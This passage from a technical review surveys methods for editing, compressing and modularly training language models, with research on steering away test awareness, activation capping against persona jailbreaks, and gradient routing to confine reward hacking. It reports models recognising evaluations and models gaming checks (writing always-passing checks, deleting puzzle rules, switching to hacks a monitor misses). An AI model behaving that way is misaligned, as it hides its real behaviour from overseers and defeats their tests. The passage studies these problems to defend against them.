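although its rate in ordinary use would be 10%. If steering halves recognition to 40%, the measured rate rises to 6.8%, which is still too low. Partial suppression can reveal that a problem exists without revealing its full size.

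In practice, suppression has been partial. In the blackmail evaluation, steering nearly stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning that it was in a test. To look for awareness that the model did not mention, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. By this measure, awareness fell substantially but remained fairly common. The measure may overstate awareness, because Anthropic counted an answer as aware if the oracle mentioned a test at any one of 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, with each error independent of the others, 64% of answers would count as aware by chance.

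This kind of suppression is safer when developers use it temporarily, to study a model before release. Permanently removing awareness of tests could make evaluations more realistic, but under Anthropic's second reading it would also make the released model easier to misuse. The problem is becoming more pressing. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

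Suppressing one state can also affect what a model detects about itself. Macar and colleagues (2026) found that removing a refusal-related direction affected how well models detected changes to their own activations.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Some methods control a state without deleting it. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses for them besides ordinary steering. Developers can monitor the directions to detect unwanted changes in character during fine-tuning, or they can add the unwanted direction during training, which is called preventative steering.

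Preventative steering pushes a model toward an unwanted trait during training so that the weights change less to produce it. If the training examples call for sycophantic answers, for instance, the steering already supplies the sycophancy. When the developer stops steering, most of the trait disappears. In Chen and colleagues' tests, steering against a trait after training could lower general knowledge scores, while preventative steering preserved them better.

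Lu and colleagues studied a broader state, how close a model is to its usual assistant character. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged their activations for each one. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction called the assistant axis. Models stayed near the assistant end when answering coding and practical questions, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

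To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the assistant axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value allowed along that axis. Suppose τ is 5. If h has a value of 7 along the axis, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If the value is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the value to 5. Capping changes only the value that is too low and doesn't change the parts of h at right angles to the axis, whereas deleting the direction would set both values to zero.

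Capping 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by giving it a different character. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. In one simulated conversation, the original Llama model encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

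The main weakness of this result is that the researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing many settings on the same kinds of tests, so the trade-off would probably look somewhat worse on new ones. The best cap was also close to the assistant's average position on the axis, so it would alter many ordinary answers as well as extreme ones. Capping may make models worse at creative writing. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the things that moved models away from the assistant, and none of the four capability tests measured how well a capped model handles such requests.

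## Can testing show that a change did no harm?

After changing a model, developers usually run benchmarks and compare the scores with the original model's. Equal scores are weak evidence that nothing broke. Each score is an average, so gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others, and a benchmark contains far fewer prompts than a released model receives.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After an edit, it gets five of those wrong and five others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, although ten of its 100 answers have changed. Much larger differences are possible. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models each score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

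Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such differences in pruned image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. The table shows their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Weights pruned | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed significantly more or less than the average |
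|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

The significance test would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the figure for 30% pruning means little. At 70%, however, pruning affected over a third of the classes unevenly, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Among these classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain. The images that pruned networks labelled differently were often hard ones that showed several objects or had a doubtful label.

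A small change Δ to the weights changes the loss on a group of inputs by about

gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of the loss for that group and H is the matrix of its curvature. Training brings the average gradient close to zero, but a small group can still have a large gradient of its own, or high curvature. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies differences in these two quantities as key causes of uneven damage, and describes a retraining method that largely corrects it.

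*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of quantising language models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls "flips".

The gains can match the losses even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. A model's wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than its right ones, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong. If compression changes 4% of the right answers, the model loses 24. If compression also changes 18% of the wrong answers, or 72, and a third of those land on the right option by chance, the model gains 24 and its accuracy stays at 60%.

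Perplexity can also stay the same when a model's predictions change. If a model gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.2 each, and after compression gives them 0.4 and 0.1, its perplexity on those tokens is 5 in both cases. Such differences matter in use. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips were significantly worse at open-ended dialogue.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, collected 5.1 million responses from ten models and 50 quantised versions of them. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantisation, with no significant change in the overall bias score. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Responses that the original model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change, so developers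 can at least predict which responses to check.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested factual knowledge in three models under 11 compression methods. On one set of questions, even mild compression turned 22–35% of previously right answers wrong, and the models often still gave the new answers with fairly high confidence. Compression did proportionally more damage to well-known facts than to obscure ones, though the pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Hooker and colleagues had found the reverse for images, where compression did the most damage to rare cases. Developers therefore can't assume that rare cases are always the ones to check.

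Damage can also depend on the language of the prompt. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruning half of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Pruned models could still pass a multiple-choice test on questions they could no longer answer without answer choices. *UniComp* (2026) also found that compression harmed multilingual performance more than English knowledge scores, but it found no consistent extra harm to languages with little training text.

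### Rare failures

A developer can detect flips by comparing the two models question by question, but only on questions that are in the test. If a fault occurs on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs on a fraction p of prompts, a developer needs to test about 3/p randomly sampled prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault on one prompt in 100,000, that is about 300,000 prompts.

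| Prompts tested | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A typical evaluation has hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 queries would occur 10,000 times daily.

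Showing that an edit made an existing fault more common is even harder. If the original model fails on one prompt in 100,000 and the edited model fails on two in 100,000, a developer would need to test each model on about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

There are ways to reduce these numbers. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a given bad answer, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They then extrapolated from the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to the highest in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

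Two newer methods change how developers sample answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more of the computation to partly written answers that seem likely to end in the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. The corrected estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces some of the failures that the original is prone to.

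All three methods require developers to define the failure they are looking for, which they can't do for a function they don't know exists. Goodfire's researchers had included maths problems in their tests, so they discovered that their edit had damaged arithmetic. They would have had no test for damage to an ability they had never thought of. Standard tests can also fail to show whether the target is gone, because unlearned models can retain knowledge that those tests don't detect.

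### Comparing full output distributions

A developer who has kept the original model can make a comparison that needs no answer key. Both models give a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can run them on the same text and measure how far the probabilities differ. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, q(v) is the changed model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. The table shows both measures for a choice between two tokens.

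| Original probabilities | Changed probabilities | Does the top token change? | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | No | 0.226 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

A benchmark that scores only the top token would detect the second change but miss the first, which is far larger. When the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the first change makes the less likely token appear four times as often.

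Because this comparison needs no labels, it can detect damage to a function that nobody has identified, as long as the model uses that function on some of the text. However, damage that affects few tokens may barely change the average. A KL divergence of 5 nats on one token in 100,000 raises the average by only 0.00005 nats. Developers should therefore also read the cases where the two models differ most.

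*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared these measures on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. A flip is any change in the most probable token, whether or not it was right. The share of tokens that flipped was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a total variation of 0.02 means that about one token in 50 will flip.

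KL divergence is harder to interpret, because two edits with the same average can flip very different numbers of tokens. A small shift in the scores changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift's size, but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, so flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Suppose one edit produces a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 tokens, and another produces 1 nat at one token and none at the others. Both average 0.01 nats, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first edit and 0.01 for the second, so the first would flip roughly ten times as many tokens. Within one model and one kind of text, KL divergence ranked copies almost perfectly. Across different models and texts, it ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

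Neither KL divergence nor the number of flips shows whether a change is harmful. Almeida Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same number of flips, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while Wanda raised it by 4.8. Both measures also compare the models on a fixed text, so they don't show how an early difference grows when each model continues from its own output. Developers still need to score complete answers to find out whether a change did harm.

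### Random changes as a control

Two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit, because the same weights can produce different answers after a restart or when the computer processes a request alongside different ones. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the answer flips beyond this background level.

A stronger control is a random change of equal size to the same weights. If the random change removes the target just as effectively, the edit was not specific to that target. If it leaves the target intact but does as much damage elsewhere, the edit's side effects are what any change of that size would cause. If the edit does more damage elsewhere than the random change, it has probably altered something that other functions depend on.

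*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses this kind of control, adding random noise with the same total squared error as the compression under study. Almeida Felicio also used random noise as a baseline and found that standard compression methods changed the gap between the top two tokens about as much as noise that caused the same KL divergence. By this measure, compression acts much like noise, which is consistent with Dutta and colleagues' observation that gains and losses nearly balanced.

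### Output vector editing, near and far from the target

Side effects are often worst on inputs that resemble the target, so developers should test there as well as on general tasks. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, did both. Their aim was to stop a model from reciting a known passage. Instead of setting neurons to zero, they changed each chosen neuron's output vector, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream:

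Δv = δ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ u

Here W is the matrix that converts the stream into token scores, u is its column for the token to suppress, and δ is the desired change in the neuron's effect on that token's score. The formula changes the other tokens' scores as little as possible. It can't keep them all the same, because OLMo-7B, the model studied most, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its stream.

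The main version changes up to five output vectors per passage, choosing the points in the passage where a change of a given size should suppress recitation the most. A stronger version changes up to 20. The researchers tested both versions on 634 passages that OLMo-7B recited, restoring the original weights after each passage. They compared the results with those of REVS, an earlier method that made an average of 376 changes per passage.

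They first checked whether the model could still recite the passages it was meant to forget. When it always chose the most probable token, it recited 14.5% of them after the five-change edit and 12.6% after REVS. They then generated 21 continuations per passage in several ways and counted a passage as recoverable if any continuation closely matched it. By this measure, REVS left more passages recoverable than the edit did, 32.0% compared with 24.5%. On a subset of 100 passages, increasing the number of continuations to 76 raised the figures to 42% for REVS and 29% for the edit.

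They then measured side effects with three kinds of test, ordered here from most to least closely related to the target. The first used other sentences in which the original model had correctly predicted one of the suppressed tokens. The second measured KL divergence on random text. The third measured perplexity and performance on three general tasks.

| Change to OLMo-7B | Passages still recoverable | Nearby predictions that became wrong | KL divergence on random text (thousandths of a nat) | Largest change on a general task (points) |
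|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 changes | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 changes | 2.1% | 53.3% | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Setting the neurons chosen by the 5-change version to zero | 71.9% | 4.7% | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Changing random neurons | 100% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The five-change edit broke almost a fifth of the nearby predictions, and the stronger version broke more than half, even though all of the changes look harmless on the general tasks. Which change does more damage also depends on how close the test text is to the target. Setting neurons to zero did much less damage than the five-change edit near the target, but it shifted predictions on random text more than three times as much.

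The random control matched the number of changes but not their size. The edit changes a neuron in proportion to how strongly its output vector already raises or lowers the target token's score. A random neuron usually has little effect on that score, so the random changes were probably much smaller. The control therefore shows that the choice of neurons matters for suppression, but not how much damage random changes of the same size would do. Counting changes can mislead in other comparisons too. After 100 passages, the five-change version had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS, with about 1/75 as many changes.

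The results for OLMo-7B didn't carry over to other models. On Llama2-7B, REVS shifted results on random text by more than 1 nat and lowered scores on the general tasks by 4 to 9 points, while the five-change edit barely affected them. The researchers had not tuned REVS for each model, and other settings reduced this damage somewhat. Even so, a method that works well on one model still needs to be tested on others.

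### One hundred edits in three orders

Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights in between. They did this three times, with the same passages in a different order each time. The original model had a perplexity of 16.6.

| Order | Perplexity after output vector editing (up to 5 changes per passage) | Change in common-sense score (points) | Perplexity after REVS | Change in common-sense score (points) |
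|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.1 | −4.5 | 19.1 | −1.0 |
| Second | 124.2 | −24.5 | 19.2 | −0.5 |
| Third | 66.1 | −15.5 | 17.8 | −0.5 |

A developer who tried only the first order and looked only at perplexity would have preferred output vector editing. Editing the same passages in the second order nearly destroyed the model. There was little warning after 50 edits, when perplexity had risen by an average of only 1.3 and no task score had fallen by more than 2.2 points on average. The edits kept working throughout, as they had in earlier experiments on repeated fact editing. Three orders of one list are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens.

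None of these tests involved compressing the edited model or training it further. Either step can undo an edit, so developers should repeat all of the tests after each step.

### Model diffing

Two models can give the same answers but compute them differently, so they may still respond differently to some later prompt. Model diffing compares the models' internal representations to find such differences. A common tool is the crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns one set of concepts shared by both models and a direction for each concept in each model. If a concept has a strong direction in only one model, the change may have added or removed it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures.

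Ordinary crosscoders work poorly on narrow changes because most of what they learn is common to the original and changed models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a crosscoder to prioritise directions that differ between the two. The researchers tested it on ten cases of fine-tuning, including false facts and emergent misalignment, in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It reliably found directions that caused the new behaviour, and did as well as simpler methods that don't use a crosscoder.

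Researchers had deliberately trained most of these behaviours into the models, so they knew what to look for. Finding an accidental loss is harder, because the developer has to recognise that one direction in a list of changed directions mattered. After a weight edit, the developer already knows which weights changed. Diffing can also show how later layers respond, but only on the text the developer runs through both the original and edited models. If none of that text activates a function, diffing will show no difference in it.

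### What a pass establishes

Suppose an edited model passes all these checks on 300,000 prompts sampled at random from real use. The developer can then be 95% confident that failures the checks can detect occur on fewer than one in 100,000 such prompts. If the output distributions of the original and edited models also barely differ on any of the sampled prompts, the functions those prompts rely on probably still work, including any that nobody has identified. For a model whose use changes little, this is good evidence that the edit meets the second condition for a safe change, that other functions still work.

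The calculation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tests, so it gives no limit on the failure rate for prompts of a different kind. If a structure matters only for prompts in a language that no current customer uses, no number of current prompts will reveal that the edit destroyed it. Attackers are a particular problem because they look for prompts that the developer didn't test. After release, a developer could keep running the original model on a sample of live prompts and compare the answers, but this would detect a new kind of failure only after users had begun to encounter it.

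## Can models be trained so that parts can be removed cleanly?

Testing an edited model is hard partly because nobody knows what else the edited weights were doing. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by setting aside weights before training for knowledge or behaviour they may later want to remove, then deleting those weights afterwards. The gates that reduce attention sinks were also chosen before training, but they replaced something that models need.

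The simplest precaution is data filtering, or leaving unwanted text out of training. It depends on accurate labels, and dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it would discard over 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces one fixed model, so a developer who wanted a second version for a vetted virology lab would have to train it separately.

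### Gradient routing

Ordinary training runs a text forward through the model to get a prediction, then works backward to compute a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward step alone and blocked some of the gradients in the backward step:

1. Before training, the developer adds some neurons to the model and reserves them for the target, such as virology.
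2. The developer labels some of the training text as belonging to the target.
3. On labelled text, the whole model makes the prediction, but the blocked gradients confine most or all of the learning to the reserved neurons.
4. On all other text, the model trains normally.
5. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons and trains briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

For a layer with output a and a mask m of ones and zeros, the blocking is one line of code:

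a′ = m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

The stop function returns its input unchanged but passes no gradient back. Masking therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, but the weights behind a masked output receive no gradient from that text through that output.

The main advantage over filtering is an effect called absorption, in which unlabelled text of the same kind also trains the reserved neurons. Cloud and colleagues propose that labelled text first builds useful features in those neurons. The whole model is used for every prediction, so these features also help predict unlabelled text on the subject, leaving less error for the other weights to learn from.

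Suppose a model recalls a virology fact with strength c + f, where c comes from the general weights and f from the reserved ones, and training raises the total from 0 to 1. Labelled text raises only f, and unlabelled text raises both equally. If half the text is labelled, f receives twice as much training as c, so training ends with f = 2/3 and c = 1/3. Deleting the reserved weights then removes two-thirds of the recall. Filtering the training data with the same labels would discard only the labelled half, and the model would learn the fact fully from the rest.

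Cloud and colleagues found some direct signs of absorption. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed learning about the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

They also trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to tell stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed the ability better than filtering did, though the model became worse at other stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. After correction for the general damage, gradient routing made it only about as hard to restore as RMU did, the unlearning method that disrupts activations.

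DEMix, a rival design, failed whenever labels were incomplete. It gives each subject its own expert network and runs only one of them on each text, so unlabelled forest stories went through the general expert. That expert had to learn about forests because the forest expert did not contribute to the predictions. This supports the idea that absorption requires the reserved weights to contribute to predictions on unlabelled text.

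Removal was less clean in a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. The researchers then briefly trained the model on ordinary text and tried to restore the biology with two examples. After this, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The final model therefore lost more biology than general ability, but deletion alone had harmed ordinary text more.

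### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed where the blocking happens. Stopping a gradient at a layer's output also changes the gradients of the weights before it, and it still lets the target text update some of the general weights. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes every gradient normally and then sets those of the general weights to zero. It treats training text in three ways:

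| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row makes the general weights practise working alone, as they will have to after the deletion.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and then removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled and measured the leakage, which is the share of this text that the general weights had learned from. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model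 learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. The researchers also measured gradients on Spanish text with all blocking switched off, and found that these gradients mainly updated the reserved weights. This is better evidence for absorption than the California test because it measures the learning directly.

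In the second experiment, the labelling errors occurred naturally. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only biology articles from the training data, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

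An article labelled as medicine can contain a lot of biology. At any level of general ability, SGTM left less knowledge of biology in the model than either filter did. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The researchers then trained each model on biology again, at 260,000 biology tokens per step, until it predicted biology as well as a model from which nothing had been removed.

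| Removal method | Steps needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| SGTM | 350 |
| Strict filter | 350 |

SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may mean little. When the researchers compared SGTM with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages. The gap between SGTM and RMU is much too large for a difference in general ability to explain.

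In small models, SGTM needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. A commenter on the 2024 forum post *Gradient Routing* had been unsure whether such methods could ever need less than ten times the computation of ordinary training.

### Four removable modules in one model

Filtering and SGTM each produce a model with one subject removed. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject alongside the main MLP in every layer:

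output = E_core(h) + Σ m_i E_i(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, E_core is the main MLP, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns with a probability the developer chooses. Lowering this probability isolates the subject better but limits how well the model learns it. On general text, the core always learns, and training sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

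The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The models trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens for each subject. The core weights still learned from half the batches of specialised text, so the isolation was only partial.

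Roland and colleagues measured performance by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model predicts a text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Removing a subject doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general knowledge of language also helps to predict specialised text. The useful comparison is therefore with a filtered model, which never trained on the subject. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on the excluded topic, and GRAM with that topic's module off scored 0.61.

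By that standard, GRAM did well. It roughly matched five separately filtered models, one for each of the four subjects alone and one with none of them, using a fifth of the training computation. Four modules that can each be on or off allow 16 configurations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. With all four modules on, a combination it had never trained in, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone.

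To test relearning, Roland and colleagues trained each model on 512 passages about a removed subject, or about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, lost most of its effect. The attack was modest, using an amount of text equal to just over 1% of what the original training data contained on each subject. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computation could partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

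GRAM had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. Its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. But with complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small addition to the weights for each subject, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) like the one SCALPEL uses. These adapters worked less well in combination, and they had no advantage over filtering when labels were missing. A developer with good labels who needs only one subject at a time may have little reason to prefer GRAM.

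The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and models with a subject removed fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased. Resistance to relearning also improved, but the attack stayed at 512 passages while the training data grew, so the attack was relatively weaker against larger models. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology was oddly high, which the researchers attribute to their training settings.

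These figures are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. The widening gap is evidence that the method keeps working at larger sizes, but it doesn't show that a larger model without its virology module is less dangerous than a smaller one.

### Removing single articles and images

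A developer may need to remove one document, such as an article whose publisher has objected to its use. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active whenever the model trains on that article.

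The method doesn't block any gradients. Every article updates the shared neurons, and these updates interfere with what the neurons have learned from any one article. An article's own neurons receive far less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that many articles repeat still accumulate in the shared neurons.

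Switching off an article's neurons sharply reduced the model's recall of facts found only in that article and left its recall of facts from other articles largely unchanged. The results broadly matched those of a model trained without the article. Both models could still infer some of the article's facts from other knowledge.

Switching off an article's neurons leaves the information in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model could switch the neurons back on. The developer can instead delete the neurons, but other articles use some of them too. Two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons in each layer, so deleting one article's neurons does little harm to any other article. Deleting the neurons for 100 articles would remove about 72% of the pool. The method therefore suits a company that runs its own model better than one that releases the weights.

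In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the harmless part of what an image generator learns from unwanted images. Their model has a separate branch for restricted subjects and splits each description between that branch and a shared one. For example, "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" for the restricted branch and "a dark object resting on sand" for the shared branch.

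In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the model saw thick strokes only on the restricted digits 5 to 9. After the researchers detached the restricted branch, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4 and no longer drew 5 to 9. Filtering the restricted digits out of the training data would also have removed every example of a thick stroke.

### Confining reward hacking to an adapter

Gradient routing can also be used on behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, which can include reward hacking. Developers can have a monitor check each attempt and lower the score for any hack it finds. But hacks that the monitor misses still earn the full score, so training may teach the model to use those instead.

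Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead use the monitor only to decide which weights to update. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes an existing model and adds two sets of neurons to every MLP block, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, at double strength. All other attempts update both adapters. Flagging an attempt doesn't change its score, so the model can't raise its score by avoiding the monitor. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

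The retain adapter also trains alone on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack. Without this step, training would never directly improve the version that the developer intends to release.

The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, using a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes one piece of code with its solution and another that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the check. It can cheat by writing a check that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the always-passing check.

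| Training method | Attempts that contained a hack |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7% |
| No countermeasure | Most |
| Points deducted for detected hacks | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Nearly zero |

When training deducted points, the model switched from writing checks that always pass to deleting the rule. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacks. After GRAFT, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, so deleting the forget adapter had not removed what the model learned about the task. Preventative steering, which also supplies an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

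The result included the kinds of hack that the monitor missed, but these had never become common during GRAFT training because the model had already found an easy way to earn the reward and had little to gain from another. This experiment shows that GRAFT can keep undetected hacks from developing, but it does not show that deletion removes them once a model has learned them.

Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model provide some evidence of removal. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the scoring wrongly gave extra points for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor detected the first three but not "indeed", so deducting points for detected words taught the model to say "indeed" constantly. In some of the six tasks, the model kept using undetected hacks throughout GRAFT training, and deleting the forget adapter afterwards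 reduced them.

Absorption could explain this, but the evidence for it is weak because gradients did not separate between the adapters as clearly as they did in SGTM. Alternatively, the forget adapter may already have made undetected hacks so likely that they produced only small updates in the retain adapter.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of the hacks. When later instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most methods produced few hacks and no method was clearly best. These results come from a single training run, and a model that can't follow an instruction to cheat may be less useful for legitimate testing.

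GRAFT can also remove too much. Honest attempts train both adapters, so some of the skill a developer wants may end up in the adapter that gets deleted. When the retain adapter wasn't trained separately, performance fell almost to zero on two of the six simple tasks. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which deducting points was known to fail, so their results don't show how often developers would need GRAFT.

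### Weight-sparse transformers

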